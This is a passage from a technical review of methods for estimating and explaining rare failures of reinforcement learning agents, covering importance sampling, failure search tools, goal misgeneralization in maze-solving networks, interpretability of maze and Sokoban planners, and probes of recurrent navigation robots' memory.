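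A bad predictor can make the method worse than random testing. Suppose that, in the example, the predictor gives hard starts a risk of one in ten million but rates easy starts correctly. Hard starts then make up only one test in 10,000. In a run of 10,000 tests, the chance of seeing no failures is 82%, compared with 33% for random testing. If a hard start does fail, that failure counts as ten, and the estimate is about nine times too high. The estimate is still unbiased, but a tester who runs the evaluation once will probably conclude that the policy is safer than it is.

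Uesato and colleagues argue that their predictor did not have this fault, because neglecting a whole group of failures would have made the estimates vary wildly. They could check this against the true failure probability, which they measured with 20 million random humanoid episodes and 5 million driving episodes. Few people who need such a method will be able to make that check. They suggest also running random testing, and using its estimate if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing and provides a 3/N bound that doesn't depend on the predictor.

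They also used the method to choose the most reliable of 50 versions of a humanoid agent, saved at regular intervals during training. Random testing produced no failures for 36 of the versions, so it could not rank those 36. The guided estimates quickly eliminated the weaker versions and led to a choice more than three times as reliable. The last version was not the safest, because reliability rose and fell during training. This would make sense if the agent seldom fell during training and so had few falls to learn from.

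### Whether weaker agents fail in related ways

The method assumes that earlier versions of an agent fail on roughly the same starts as the final one. In the ideal case, risk is a product g(x)h(θ), where g is the difficulty of start x and h is the weakness of agent version θ. The predictor can then learn g from weak agents, and errors in h don't matter because they multiply every risk by the same factor, which changes neither the ranking of starts nor the density q. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the final agent fails in entirely different ways.

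In one comparison, they tested the assumption fairly directly by re-running the final humanoid agents from the exact starts that had led to failures in training. The median number of episodes to a first failure was 10,000, about a tenth of the number for random testing, so past failures were informative. But one of the five agents didn't fail from any of the old starts, although it could still fall from others.

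In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with three agents, which parked a car, kept a humanoid upright and drove a car by camera. They took the starts recorded during each agent's training and re-ran them with the final agent. The rates below are approximate, calculated from the counts and failure rates they report.

| Task | Old failures that now passed | Old passes that now failed | Final failure rate on old failures | Final failure rate on old passes |
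|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 71 | 20 | 40% | 0.5% |
| Humanoid | 439 | 406 | 41% | 4% |
| Driving | 227 | 291 | 62% | 6% |

The final humanoid and driving agents were about ten times as likely to fail on starts where an earlier version had failed as on other starts, and the parking agent was nearly 90 times as likely. This supports the assumption as a tendency, but between about 30% and 57% of the final agents' failures came from starts on which the earlier version had succeeded. Some of these changes must be due to chance, since each start was rerun only once and the outcome also depends on Z. The failure rates were between 1% and 13%, so the results may not apply to failures that occur once in 100,000 episodes.

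Xu and colleagues also tested whether a predictor could do better than the records themselves by learning what the failing starts have in common. They trained a small network on starts and outcomes. Given one start on which the final agent failed and one on which it passed, the network gave the failing one a higher score about 70% of the time. Their own predictor, DreamTest, did so about 80 to 83% of the time. DreamTest is a world model, a network that learns from the step-by-step training records how an episode unfolds, and it simulates the whole episode before scoring the start. When the researchers shortened the simulated episodes, the predictions got worse on all three tasks. This suggests that useful information about failures lies in how the agent and its surroundings interact, not only in the start.

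Searches also found more failures when the predictions were better. In each task, the best combination of DreamTest models and a search method found between 12 and 22 new failures in 50 runs, whereas random testing found at most four. Earlier comparisons of this kind need some caution. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) reports that its search found 50% more failures than the sampling approach of Uesato and colleagues, and that these failures were 78% more diverse. But some versions of the search start from recorded failures, and Xu and colleagues point out that such a search can reproduce them. In one of Xu and colleagues' driving tests, 33 of about 37 failures were exact repeats.

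DreamTest ranks starts by risk but doesn't estimate failure probabilities. Efficient importance sampling also needs the ratios between those risks to be roughly right.

### Recent estimates for robots and other systems

The tester in the DeepMind experiments chose only the start of each episode. In many systems, what happens along the way is at least as important, for example a gust of wind or a run of bad sensor readings. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, train a network that chooses a disturbance at every step, depending on the system's current state. If d is the normal density of disturbances and q the altered one, an episode has the weight

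w = ∏ₜ d(xₜ | sₜ) / q(xₜ | sₜ)

where xₜ is the disturbance and sₜ the state at step t. On four test systems, this gave more accurate estimates than random testing and earlier forms of importance sampling.

Long episodes are difficult because the weight is the product of the ratios at every step. A ratio of 1.2 at each of 40 steps gives a weight of about 1,470, while a ratio of 0.8 gives about 0.0001. A few episodes can then dominate the estimate, so the altered disturbances must stay close to the normal ones except where a change makes failure much more likely.

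He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, applied step-by-step weights to a learned walking policy for a simulated four-legged robot. A small network scored the risk of 10,000 possible bumps and hollows in the ground, and they sampled the risky ones more often. From about 120,000 episodes, they estimated a failure probability of 3.58 in 10,000. These episodes contained at least 681 failures, compared with the 43 or so expected from the same number of random episodes. After they retrained the policy on risky terrain and combined it with the original, the estimate fell to 1.47 in 10,000. These figures apply to a chosen grid of terrain shapes, which He and colleagues note may not match the conditions a robot meets in use.

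They also tested a real robot arm that put a banana on a plate. From 50 weighted trials, they estimated that the original policy failed 11.15% of the time (95% interval: 6.2% to 16.7%). The estimate for the improved system was 3.72% (1.3% to 6.6%). The weights were so uneven that the 50 trials were only about as informative as 12 equally weighted ones (an effective sample size of 12.44). The intervals come from repeatedly resampling the same 50 trials, so they can't account for a kind of failure that none of those trials contained.

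Choosing tests carefully may often save only a modest share of trials on real robots. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, ran 2,331 real-robot trials and chose each new test for how much it would reveal about the policy's performance. This typically saved at least 20 to 40% of the trials that random testing would have needed. They aimed to map performance across conditions such as object position and camera angle, which is a different task from estimating one very small probability.

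An older approach, subset simulation, divides a rare failure into stages. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 episodes might consist of five stages, each of which follows from the previous one about one time in ten. Estimating five probabilities of 10% takes far fewer runs than estimating their product directly. But the tester needs a score for how close an episode came to failure, and Uesato and colleagues, who had only a yes-or-no outcome, rejected such methods for that reason. *SCARCE* learns the score from data, so an expert doesn't have to design it, although a learned score can presumably overlook a kind of failure missing from its data.

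Other work tries to cover the full range of failures or to set firmer limits on the estimation error. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trains a generative model to produce driving failures directly. In a scenario with widely scattered failures, its samples matched the true failures more closely than samples from the cross-entropy method, a standard form of adaptive importance sampling. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator whose accuracy is guaranteed, at a stated confidence level, after a finite number of samples.

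Learned simulators could reduce the computation needed for all of these tests, but they may misrepresent the failures being studied. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared seven world models with conventional simulators or real robots. Models that matched a policy's success rate did not always reproduce how the policy failed or the conditions under which success turned into failure. It therefore seems safer to use a world model to choose which tests to run in the original simulator, as Xu and colleagues do, than to count failures inside the world model.

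### Turning failures into descriptions

After collecting many failures, a tester looks for what they have in common. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) does this with a tool called STARLA, which uses a genetic algorithm to combine and alter recorded episodes over several generations. The search favours episodes with low reward, a high predicted chance of failure, or actions that the policy chose by a narrow margin. STARLA then runs the resulting episodes with the agent and keeps only those that the agent can carry out and that end in failure.

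One of the two tasks was Cart-Pole, in which a policy moves a cart left and right to balance a pole. The researchers counted an episode as faulty if the cart left its track. With 5,441 episodes each, STARLA found 2,367 faulty ones on average and random testing found 1,789. These failures were far from rare, since about a third of the random episodes were faulty.

To describe the failures, Zolfagharian and colleagues grouped situations together if the policy's network predicted similar future rewards for each action in them. They then recorded which groups occurred in each episode and trained decision trees to separate faulty episodes from successful ones. One rule predicts a fault if groups 12 and 23 occur and group 5 does not. The researchers interpreted it by looking at typical positions, speeds and angles in each group. In groups 12 and 23, the cart is near the right edge and the pole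 leans strongly to the right, so the policy can keep the pole up only by driving the cart off the track. In group 5, the cart is further from the edge and the pole is more upright, so the policy has room to recover.

The Cart-Pole rules had a median precision of 98.75% (the share of predicted faults that were real) and a median recall of 98.9% (the share of real faults that they predicted). Half the episodes in the data were faulty, so these figures imply a false alarm in about 1.25% of successful episodes. If the policy failed once in 1,000 episodes, about 7% of the alarms would be correct, and if it failed once in 110,000, fewer than one in 1,000 would be. The faulty episodes also came from the search and the successful ones from random runs, so the trees may have learned partly to tell these two sources apart.

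Even a perfectly accurate rule of this kind would describe only the last moments before the failure, when the policy has no good option left, and would not explain why the policy let the cart drift to the edge. Missing information is an unlikely cause, because the policy receives the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation. The standard reward is a more likely cause, since it does little to discourage leaving the track, as Zolfagharian and colleagues note. One could test this by retraining the policy with a penalty for leaving the track and checking whether the same rule still predicts failures.

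Uesato and colleagues report that, in the DeepMind driving task, training the car on tracks with sharper turns lowered its failure probability roughly 20-fold. This is some evidence that a lack of practice on difficult turns had caused many of the crashes, although the policy may instead have learned from the harder tracks to drive more cautiously everywhere.

Researchers can also test a description of a failure by using it to recreate the failure. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried this with a commercial planner for self-driving trucks, which follows a hierarchy of rules and is not a learned policy. In simulation, another vehicle cut in front of the truck while noise distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Random noise caused no collisions in 2,000 episodes. A reinforcement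 learning agent that chose the noise caused collisions in about 95% of 300 episodes, and a generative model caused nine in another 300. In five of those nine, the truck could still have braked in time despite the errors in the other vehicle's estimated position.

Warner and colleagues then reduced 300 noise sequences that led to failures to three typical patterns and fed these back into the simulation. The patterns reproduced the failures in the same scenario and in similar ones. This is stronger evidence than a rule that only predicts failures, because the researchers controlled the suspected cause and observed its effect. It shows that certain errors in the perceived position are enough to cause a collision, but not which part of the planner responds badly to them. The noise model was also a deliberate upper limit on sensor error, so the results do not give a collision rate for real roads.

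## Maze-solving networks that see the whole map

DeepMind's maze agents could not see past the nearest wall, and the truck planner worked from distorted positions. Other networks receive an accurate image of the whole maze but still fail in systematic ways, which neither hidden walls nor sensor noise can explain. For three of these networks, researchers have proposed fairly specific explanations that we can test on new mazes.

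### A mouse that passes the cheese

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a policy to steer a mouse through computer-generated mazes to a piece of cheese that was always in the top-right corner. When they placed the cheese at random, the mouse ignored it and went to the empty corner. They call this goal misgeneralization because the mouse still navigated unfamiliar mazes competently.

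Their formal definition compares two explanations of a path τ. Either an agent pursuing some reward function R produced it, or a "device" d did, meaning a policy that nobody optimized for anything. With prior probabilities η over reward functions and devices, the two explanations give the path these probabilities:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η_dev(d)

Goal misgeneralization occurs if the policy earns little reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) is larger than p_dev(τ), on average over its paths.

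Suppose the mouse takes the correct turn towards the corner at 20 junctions in a row, each with two exits. A device that turns at random would do this about once in a million runs. An agent that pursues the corner would nearly always do it, so even if the prior gives that goal a probability of only 1 in 1,000, the agent explanation is still about 1,000 times as probable as the random one. But the result depends on which devices the prior includes. A device that goes up or right whenever possible, for example, would reach the corner in some mazes without pursuing anything. Langosco and colleagues computed the two probabilities only in a small grid world.

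This kind of failure can arise only when the training mazes are varied enough to teach general navigation and some other goal coincides with the reward throughout training. Varied mazes with the cheese always in the corner meet both conditions. The policy sees the entire maze, but nothing in its training indicates whether the reward comes from the cheese or from the corner. Ghosh and colleagues describe this kind of hidden uncertainty with the epistemic POMDP.

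In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It usually went to the gem (89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the line to get there). The training data fit both "line" and "yellow" as the goal, so they didn't determine which one the mouse would learn. Choosing the gem was a failure only if the designers meant "line".

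Varying the goal's location during training makes the failure less common. In CoinRun, a game in which the coin is normally at the far right of the level, placing it at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In the maze, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region in the corner. As they enlarged this region, the policy found cheese elsewhere more often, but location continued to influence it until the region was quite large. Like the minimax regret experiments, these experiments identify a cause in the training data, but they do not explain why the same policy goes to the cheese in one maze and to the corner in the next.

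### What the cheese channels explain

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies that question in one of 15 networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During this network's training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. The network has no memory and chooses each move from the current image alone.

Mini and colleagues ran the policy once in each of 10,000 mazes. They kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside the top-right region and the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner split at some point, which they call the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. The 28.6% failure rate is high, but it applies to situations that never occurred in training. If such a maze came up once in 1,000 episodes and the policy succeeded in all the others, it would fail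 about once in 3,500 episodes.

The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of three distances was larger: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance between those two points. A logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum, used these distances to predict the outcome correctly in 82.4% of the mazes held back for testing. Always predicting that the mouse would reach the cheese would be right in 71.4%, so the regression made a little over a third fewer errors.

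Most of this improvement came from the distance between the cheese and the corner. Without it, accuracy fell to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point. The straight-line distance from the decision square shouldn't matter to a mouse that has to follow corridors, but Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it. The evidence for this is fairly weak. They compared 13 networks, each trained with a different size of cheese region, and the effect of the straight-line distance was zero or reversed in four of them. The other two distances had the expected effect in all 13.

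Some of the remaining errors may be due to chance, because the policy samples its actions and each maze was run only once. Repeating the runs, as in the test that separated Policy F from Policy R, would show how much of the outcome the maze determines. In some mazes, the mouse went neither to the cheese nor to the corner, and this third behaviour also needs explaining.

About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers laid out like the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels and found 11 with high values at the cheese's location. They tested these 11 with activation patching, copying the channels' activity from one maze into another. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the two mazes, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore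 influence behaviour mainly through the cheese's location, although they seem to carry something else as well, given the 11%.

The researchers also made a much simpler edit, setting just one of the 32,768 numbers at that point in the network, in channel 55, to +5.5. The mouse then often went to the part of the maze corresponding to that number and ignored the real cheese.

This control was only partial. Mini and colleagues measured it by removing the cheese, choosing a target square, and taking the geometric mean of the probabilities the policy gave to each correct move toward it. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average over all target squares was 0.647 after editing channel 55 and 0.695 after editing all 11 channels. A policy that gave every correct move a probability of 0.65 would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only about 1% of the time. The edits also worked less well for targets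 far from the path to the top-right corner. Placing real cheese on the target worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese.

Mini and colleagues also recorded the difference in activity between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this difference usually made the mouse behave as if the cheese were invisible, but adding it did not change how often the mouse chose the cheese. Adding a similar vector for the corner made the mouse more likely to go there, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to do so. If one adjustable quantity set the strength of the corner goal, subtraction should have weakened it, so this part of the mechanism remains unclear.

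Misused information fits best of the three classes of cause. The image shows the cheese, and the channels track its location across many positions, yet the mouse often goes elsewhere. Checking the channels separately in the mazes where the mouse ignored the cheese would help. Even if they were accurate there, they would explain how the network locates cheese, but not why the mouse sometimes goes to the corner instead. Editing channel 55 may amount to showing the network cheese that isn't there, and the mouse sometimes ignores this false cheese, as it does real cheese.

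Networks with several goals may not have such dedicated channels. In Heist, another maze game from the Procgen suite, the policy has to collect up to three coloured keys in a fixed order before it can reach a gem. One network trained on Heist used the same channels for all the keys and the gem, but their activity had a different strength for each object. In a test maze with no locks and one object in each of four arms, the network took the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every number in one layer sent it to the green key 94% of the time. Setting the activity to zero over three of the arms sent it into the fourth every time, although all the paths remained open.

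Sparse autoencoders did not separate this shared activity into one feature per object, so someone looking for a "red key channel" like the mouse network's cheese channels would probably not have found one. Most of these results come from a single saved version of one small network, so it is unclear how common this arrangement is.

### A network that fills dead ends

*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2026) describes DT-Net, which receives an image of a maze with a start and a target, applies the same block of layers to it repeatedly, and outputs an image of the path. DT-Net is not a navigation policy, because it marks the whole route at once and makes no moves. It was trained on 9 × 9 mazes that had no loops and always had the start at a dead end. With 3,000 repetitions, it solved all 100 test mazes of the same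 type at each size tested, up to 99 × 99.

DT-Net's accuracy dropped quickly as loops became more common in the mazes, and further repetitions did not help. Knutson and colleagues noticed that the wrong answers contained entire loops from the maze, which is characteristic of a procedure called dead-end filling. This procedure repeatedly fills in every square that has only one open neighbour, except the start and the target. When no such square is left, the squares still open are the answer.

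Here is a small maze with a loop, in which S is the start, T is the target, and lines join neighbouring open squares:

```
S — a — b — c — T
    |       |
    d — e — f
        |
        g — h
```

1. Square h has only one open neighbour, g, so the procedure fills h.
2. Square g now has only one open neighbour, e, so the procedure fills g.
3. Square e still has two open neighbours, d and f. Every other open square between the start and the target also has at least two, so the procedure stops.

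The shortest path is S, a, b, c, T, but the answer also contains d, e and f. Dead-end filling cannot remove the longer route, because no square on it is a dead end and the procedure never compares lengths. If a wall separated d from e, the maze would have no loop, and the procedure would fill d and h in the first round, then g, e and f, leaving only the correct path.

Knutson and colleagues ran dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with various numbers of loops, and compared the results with DT-Net's. The two agreed on 98.8% of the mazes, including mazes where both gave the same wrong answer. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation between loops and failures, because dead-end filling predicts exactly which squares the network will mark by mistake. A second network, PI-Net, gave similar answers but often left out parts of the route, so it had a low rate of exact agreement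 with dead-end filling.

*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a short note from the research group FAR AI, supports this by describing how the output of a network with the same design changed with each repetition. Negative values appeared at the dead ends and spread along the corridors, while positive values spread from the start and the target. At an intersection, the spreading paused until only one branch was undecided. This always happens eventually in a maze without loops, but may never happen if the maze has a loop. Anyone who had worked out this procedure could therefore have predicted that the network would have trouble with loops before testing it on any.

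One failure was not predictable in this way. Knutson and colleagues moved the start to squares with more than one exit, in mazes that still had no loops. Dead-end filling solves all such mazes, but DT-Net's accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, and PI-Net's from 100% to 94%. The researchers found no clear difference between the mazes the networks solved and those they did not. Some wrong answers were off by one or two pixels, and others lacked large parts of the path.

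Accuracy fell steadily as the number of exits from the start increased, and the failure rate stayed roughly the same in larger mazes. Both findings suggest that the problem begins near the start. In training, the start had only one exit, which had to be on the correct path, so the network could safely spread positive values through it. With two exits, doing the same might mark a wrong corridor. This is only a guess, and it doesn't easily explain the answers with large missing parts. Watching the output develop on these mazes, as the FAR AI note did for an ordinary one, would be a good test.

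Knutson and colleagues also found that, after thousands of repetitions, DT-Net's activity usually alternated between two states instead of settling. They found no connection between this alternation and accuracy. PI-Net's activity always settled, yet PI-Net did worse on large mazes.

The failure on loops plausibly comes from the training data. In the training mazes, which had no loops, "mark everything that isn't part of a dead end" and "mark the shortest path" give the same answer, so training could not favour the second rule. Knutson and colleagues suggest that this may be a case of goal misgeneralization. The lengths of both routes can be worked out from the image, but a network that only fills dead ends never computes them, so it probably doesn't represent them.

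To test the effect of the training data, Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on 9 × 9 mazes, some of which had loops. Even a very small number of loops greatly improved overall accuracy, particularly for DT-Net. However, the new networks were worse at solving mazes larger than those in training. Their remaining failures were also harder to predict, because their mistakes were less consistent and the researchers could not match the networks' behaviour to any known procedure.

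### A network that plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network that learned the game by trial and error on 10 × 10 levels with four boxes. The network sees the whole level at every step, so it uses its memory to work out a plan rather than to keep track of hidden squares.

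The memory has 96 channels, each laid out like the level. Taufeeque and colleagues labelled 59 of them as path channels, which hold planned moves. A high value at a square in a "push right" channel means a box on that square will later move right. Some channels mainly hold moves for the next ten steps, and others hold moves further ahead, so the network can plan to push two boxes through the same square in different directions at different times.

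The researchers tested these labels by erasing what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing all 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. Editing the box-movement channels to produce a different move worked 86.3% of the time.

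The network builds its plan in the path channels, using small grids of weights called kernels that act on each square and its neighbours:

1. Some kernels respond to boxes and targets in the image and mark possible moves next to them.
2. Plan-extension kernels lengthen these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They extend a path more strongly in a straight line than around a corner.
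3. A path that runs into a wall receives a negative value there. The same kernels carry this value back along the path and erase it, which allows another route to develop.
4. If two directions compete on the same square, each weakens the other, and the one with a small lead soon eliminates its rival. Taufeeque and colleagues call this the winner-takes-all mechanism.

Suppose a box needs to move two squares right and two squares down. Routes that start right and routes that start down are equally short, and both appear in the channels at first. The winner-takes-all step then removes one of them. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels in a level of this type, both routes stayed active.

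If negative values at walls erase bad paths, removing them should leave the network with impossible plans. Taufeeque and colleagues made these values positive in one level, and the resulting plan went straight through a wall. They then repeated the test on moments from 512 levels when a planned move was fading next to a negative value. Making that value positive stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels, but only 48.9% for the short-term ones. They note that negative values in the short-term channels also have other uses, such as in the winner-takes-all step.

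A second prediction is that the network can choose a longer route if that route has a head start. The path channels don't measure route length, and the network normally chooses the shorter route because it takes less time to complete. To test the prediction, the researchers placed two unfinished routes in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one was two, it chose the shorter one. The experiment confirmed the predicted error, but the researchers had to set up the memory artificially to produce it.

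The third test concerned failures found in earlier work. The network can solve many levels larger than those in training, but it fails on some simple ones. It solved a level made of zigzag corridors only up to 15 × 15. It solved a level that required backtracking at 20 × 20, but not at 30 × 30 or 40 × 40. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the values in the path channels faded as the plan grew longer. When they multiplied the weights that update and maintain the memory by 1.2, the network solved the zigzag level up to 25 × 25 and the backtracking level up to 40 × 40.

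A simplified calculation shows why such a small change can matter. If each new square kept 80% of the previous value, a plan would have 11% of its original strength after 10 squares and about 0.1% after 30. Multiplying by 1.2 would raise the 80% to 96%, which would leave 29% after 30 squares but less than 2% after 100. Multiplying by 1.4 would raise it to 112%, so even wrong paths would grow stronger as they got longer. The real network has many more interacting parts but behaved similarly. With a factor of 1.2, plans still faded on much larger levels. The paper's main text recommends a factor of 1.4, but its appendix shows a 40 × 40 level where, at that setting, the plan got stuck in a loop and the network could not backtrack.

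There is good evidence that the fading plans cause the failure, because changing the suspected quantity removed it. The network could see the whole level throughout but did not represent a complete route. Its original output stage works only on 10 × 10 levels, so for larger ones the researchers used a simple substitute that chose the same action as the original 77.9% of the time. This substitute could have caused some of the failures on large levels, but it cannot explain why strengthening the memory weights helped.

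On levels of normal size, acting too early seems to be a more important cause. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), an article on earlier research into this network, reports that the network sometimes pushed boxes into a position from which it could not solve the level. When the researchers let it process the first image for several extra steps before moving, it solved the same level. The image did not change during those steps, so they gave the network more time to compute but no new information.

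On levels that the network could solve only with extra time, it took much longer to place the first three boxes but about the same time to place the fourth. *Pacing Outside the Box* interprets this as a sign that the network is greedy by default, placing the easy boxes first even when this blocks the others. Based on the mechanism, one possible explanation is that the network sometimes makes an irreversible push before its paths have connected. Researchers could test this by checking whether the path channels contained a complete plan for every box just before such pushes.

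Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels, plan-extension kernels and winner-takes-all connections in four other networks trained from different random starts, so the mechanism is not unique to one network. But their account doesn't explain when the network switches from one box to another. Moving the player by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle's shape, can also make the network choose a different and sometimes worse plan for no apparent reason. This sensitivity could easily produce rare failures, and the known mechanism does not predict where they will occur.

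### Predicting failures before they happen

Dead-end filling would be the most useful of the three explanations for predicting, without running the network, whether it would fail on a new maze or level. For each maze that starts at a dead end, it predicts whether the network will fail and exactly what mistake it will make, and it is almost always right. However, nothing in the procedure indicates where it stops applying. It would have predicted perfect accuracy for starts with several exits, where DT-Net failed 28% of the time.

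The Sokoban mechanism gives less precise predictions about individual levels, but it is the better causal explanation. Researchers used it to find an error, rather than explaining one they had already observed, and to repair a known failure by changing the weights. It also gives testers reason to suspect levels with very long routes, so it could help them decide where to search. They would still have to run the network to find out which ordinary levels it fails.

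The three distances predict whether the mouse will ignore the cheese better than guessing does, but they are still wrong about one maze in six. The cheese channels roughly predict what will happen after an edit, but nobody has used them to predict which unedited mazes will make the mouse ignore the cheese.

In all three cases, a researcher can make the prediction from the map alone because the network also sees the whole map. The map would not be enough to predict a first-person agent's next move, which may also depend on which parts of the maze the agent has seen and what it has retained of them.

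## What recurrent agents remember of places out of view

A wall that has left a robot's view can affect the robot's next move only if its memory has kept some trace of the wall. Four studies looked for such traces in recurrent agents, and two of them also changed selected parts of the memory to test whether the agents used the traces.

### A physical robot with a recurrent memory

Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, studied a wheeled robot at Naver Labs Europe that drives to given coordinates in a building. The robot has no map. A single network, trained end to end, turns its sensor readings into commands for forward speed and turning speed three times a second. At each step, the network receives:

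- a colour image;
- distances to nearby surfaces, from four depth cameras;
- two estimates of the robot's position and speed, one from its wheels (odometry) and one from a localization program that uses a laser scanner;
- the goal's coordinates relative to the starting point;
- the previous action.

A recurrent network combines these inputs with its previous memory, and a single linear layer then chooses among 28 pairs of speeds using only the new memory. Current sensor readings therefore affect the action only through the memory. This complicates probing, because a wall that a probe finds in the memory may be one the robot currently senses rather than one it remembers.

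The researchers trained the policy for 500 million steps in a simulator that modelled how the real robot speeds up, slows down and lags behind its commands. They then tested it in 262 episodes on the real robot. In the main test of 80 episodes, it stopped within a metre of the goal in 92.5% of episodes and failed in the other six. A policy trained in a simulator where speeds changed instantly succeeded in only two of 20 real episodes.

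The researchers mapped the robot's decisions in three of the four rounds of the main test. The robot failed on the same route in all three, so that route accounts for at least half of the six failures. The robot therefore resembles Policy F, which always fails on one layout, more than Policy R, which fails at random.

### Reading the robot's future path

To test whether the memory contains a model of the robot's motion, Janny and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the robot's position at each of the next 20 steps, up to about six seconds ahead, using only the current memory. On 39,000 simulated trajectories in unfamiliar buildings, the average error after six seconds was 0.77 metres. The robot could travel about six metres in that time, so the memory contains some information about where the robot is going, although the predictions soon became unreliable at longer range.

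A second set of probes also received the goal and one action, which reduced the error to 0.44 metres. That result is harder to interpret because the robot chose that action just before it reached the predicted position, so these probes had information from the future. In a third test, the researchers ran the robot's own memory update forward without new observations and read the position from the result, with an error of 0.56 metres.

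Janny and colleagues argue that such accuracy requires both a learned model of the robot's motion and a short-range plan, since the robot's future position depends on actions it has not yet taken. Some of the predicted paths also turned where the real ones did. But a robot usually keeps moving in roughly the same way and heads towards its goal. A probe given only the current speed, direction and goal would show how much of the accuracy comes from these regularities, and the improvement over that probe would be the evidence for a plan.

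The same difficulty arises in a study of much longer paths. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained agents in ForageWorld, a simulated arena of 96 × 96 squares where an agent sees only the 9 × 11 squares around it. It must eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators, and its food comes in patches that run out and slowly refill. Each episode has a new layout. The agents had a recurrent memory of 512 units, and besides maximizing reward, they had to report their position relative to the starting point. This added an extra term to the training objective,

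L = E[‖p̂_t − p_t‖²]

where p_t is the true position and p̂_t the reported one.

Linear probes could then read the agent's position 50 to 100 steps into the past or future from its present memory, more accurately than a baseline that used the average distance travelled per step. In a later article with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) call the predictions of future positions a strong indicator of planning. However, a probe that reads only the current position can also predict something about where the agent will go. The agent starts in the centre, so once it is 40 squares to the east, it has only about eight squares left in that direction, and the probe can predict that it will soon move west. The agents also tended to return to the starting point, which would make such predictions more accurate.

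When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed the extra training objective, leaving only reward, linear probes for position did no better than chance. The agents trained without it also did worse in large arenas, though not in small ones. The main result therefore does not show that any recurrent agent in such a world will learn to keep track of its position.

The agents' choices are better evidence that they remembered places out of view. Simmons-Edler and colleagues analyzed which food patch an agent returned to, based on the situation 50 steps before it ate. Agents preferred patches they had visited recently and where they had seen more cows (their food), and avoided patches where they had met more predators. Many of these patches must have been outside the 9 × 11 window then, so memory probably affected the choice. Agents without a recurrent memory often got trapped in small loops and died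 much sooner.

### Obstacles in view and out of view

To find out whether the Naver robot's memory contains the layout of its surroundings, Janny and colleagues trained another probe to map the free and blocked space in a 3 × 3 metre square around the robot. They trained it on simulated homes and tested it in their own building, both in simulation and with memories recorded from the real robot. The maps matched the building well, even around doors and transparent walls, but errors were large in the zone that the depth cameras do not cover.

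A map would depend most on memory in that zone. A moving robot has often seen part of it a few seconds earlier, so if the network had kept a detailed record of nearby walls, the probe should have been able to fill in some of the gap. The errors there suggest that much of the map came from current sensor readings, although the memory might still hold the missing walls in a form this probe could not read.

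Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022), in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, found a similar pattern with iSEE, their system for probing agents in simulated rooms. The agents all had a recurrent memory and were trained either to search for a named object or to go to given coordinates. Good agents seldom bump into things, so the researchers made every agent follow paths recorded by a person who explored the rooms, collided with things on purpose and returned to places already visited. They trained probes on 59 of these recordings and tested them on 42 others, about 48,000 time steps in all. The probes were sets of decision trees, which can pick up relationships that a linear probe would miss.

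In the better of the two object-searching agents, the probe could predict with some accuracy whether the space two grid steps ahead was free. Given one free space and one blocked one, it scored the free one higher 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell for spaces further to the side and was lowest for those behind the agent. The memory contained some information about whether the agent had visited a place before, but collisions were hard to predict from the memory of any of the agents.

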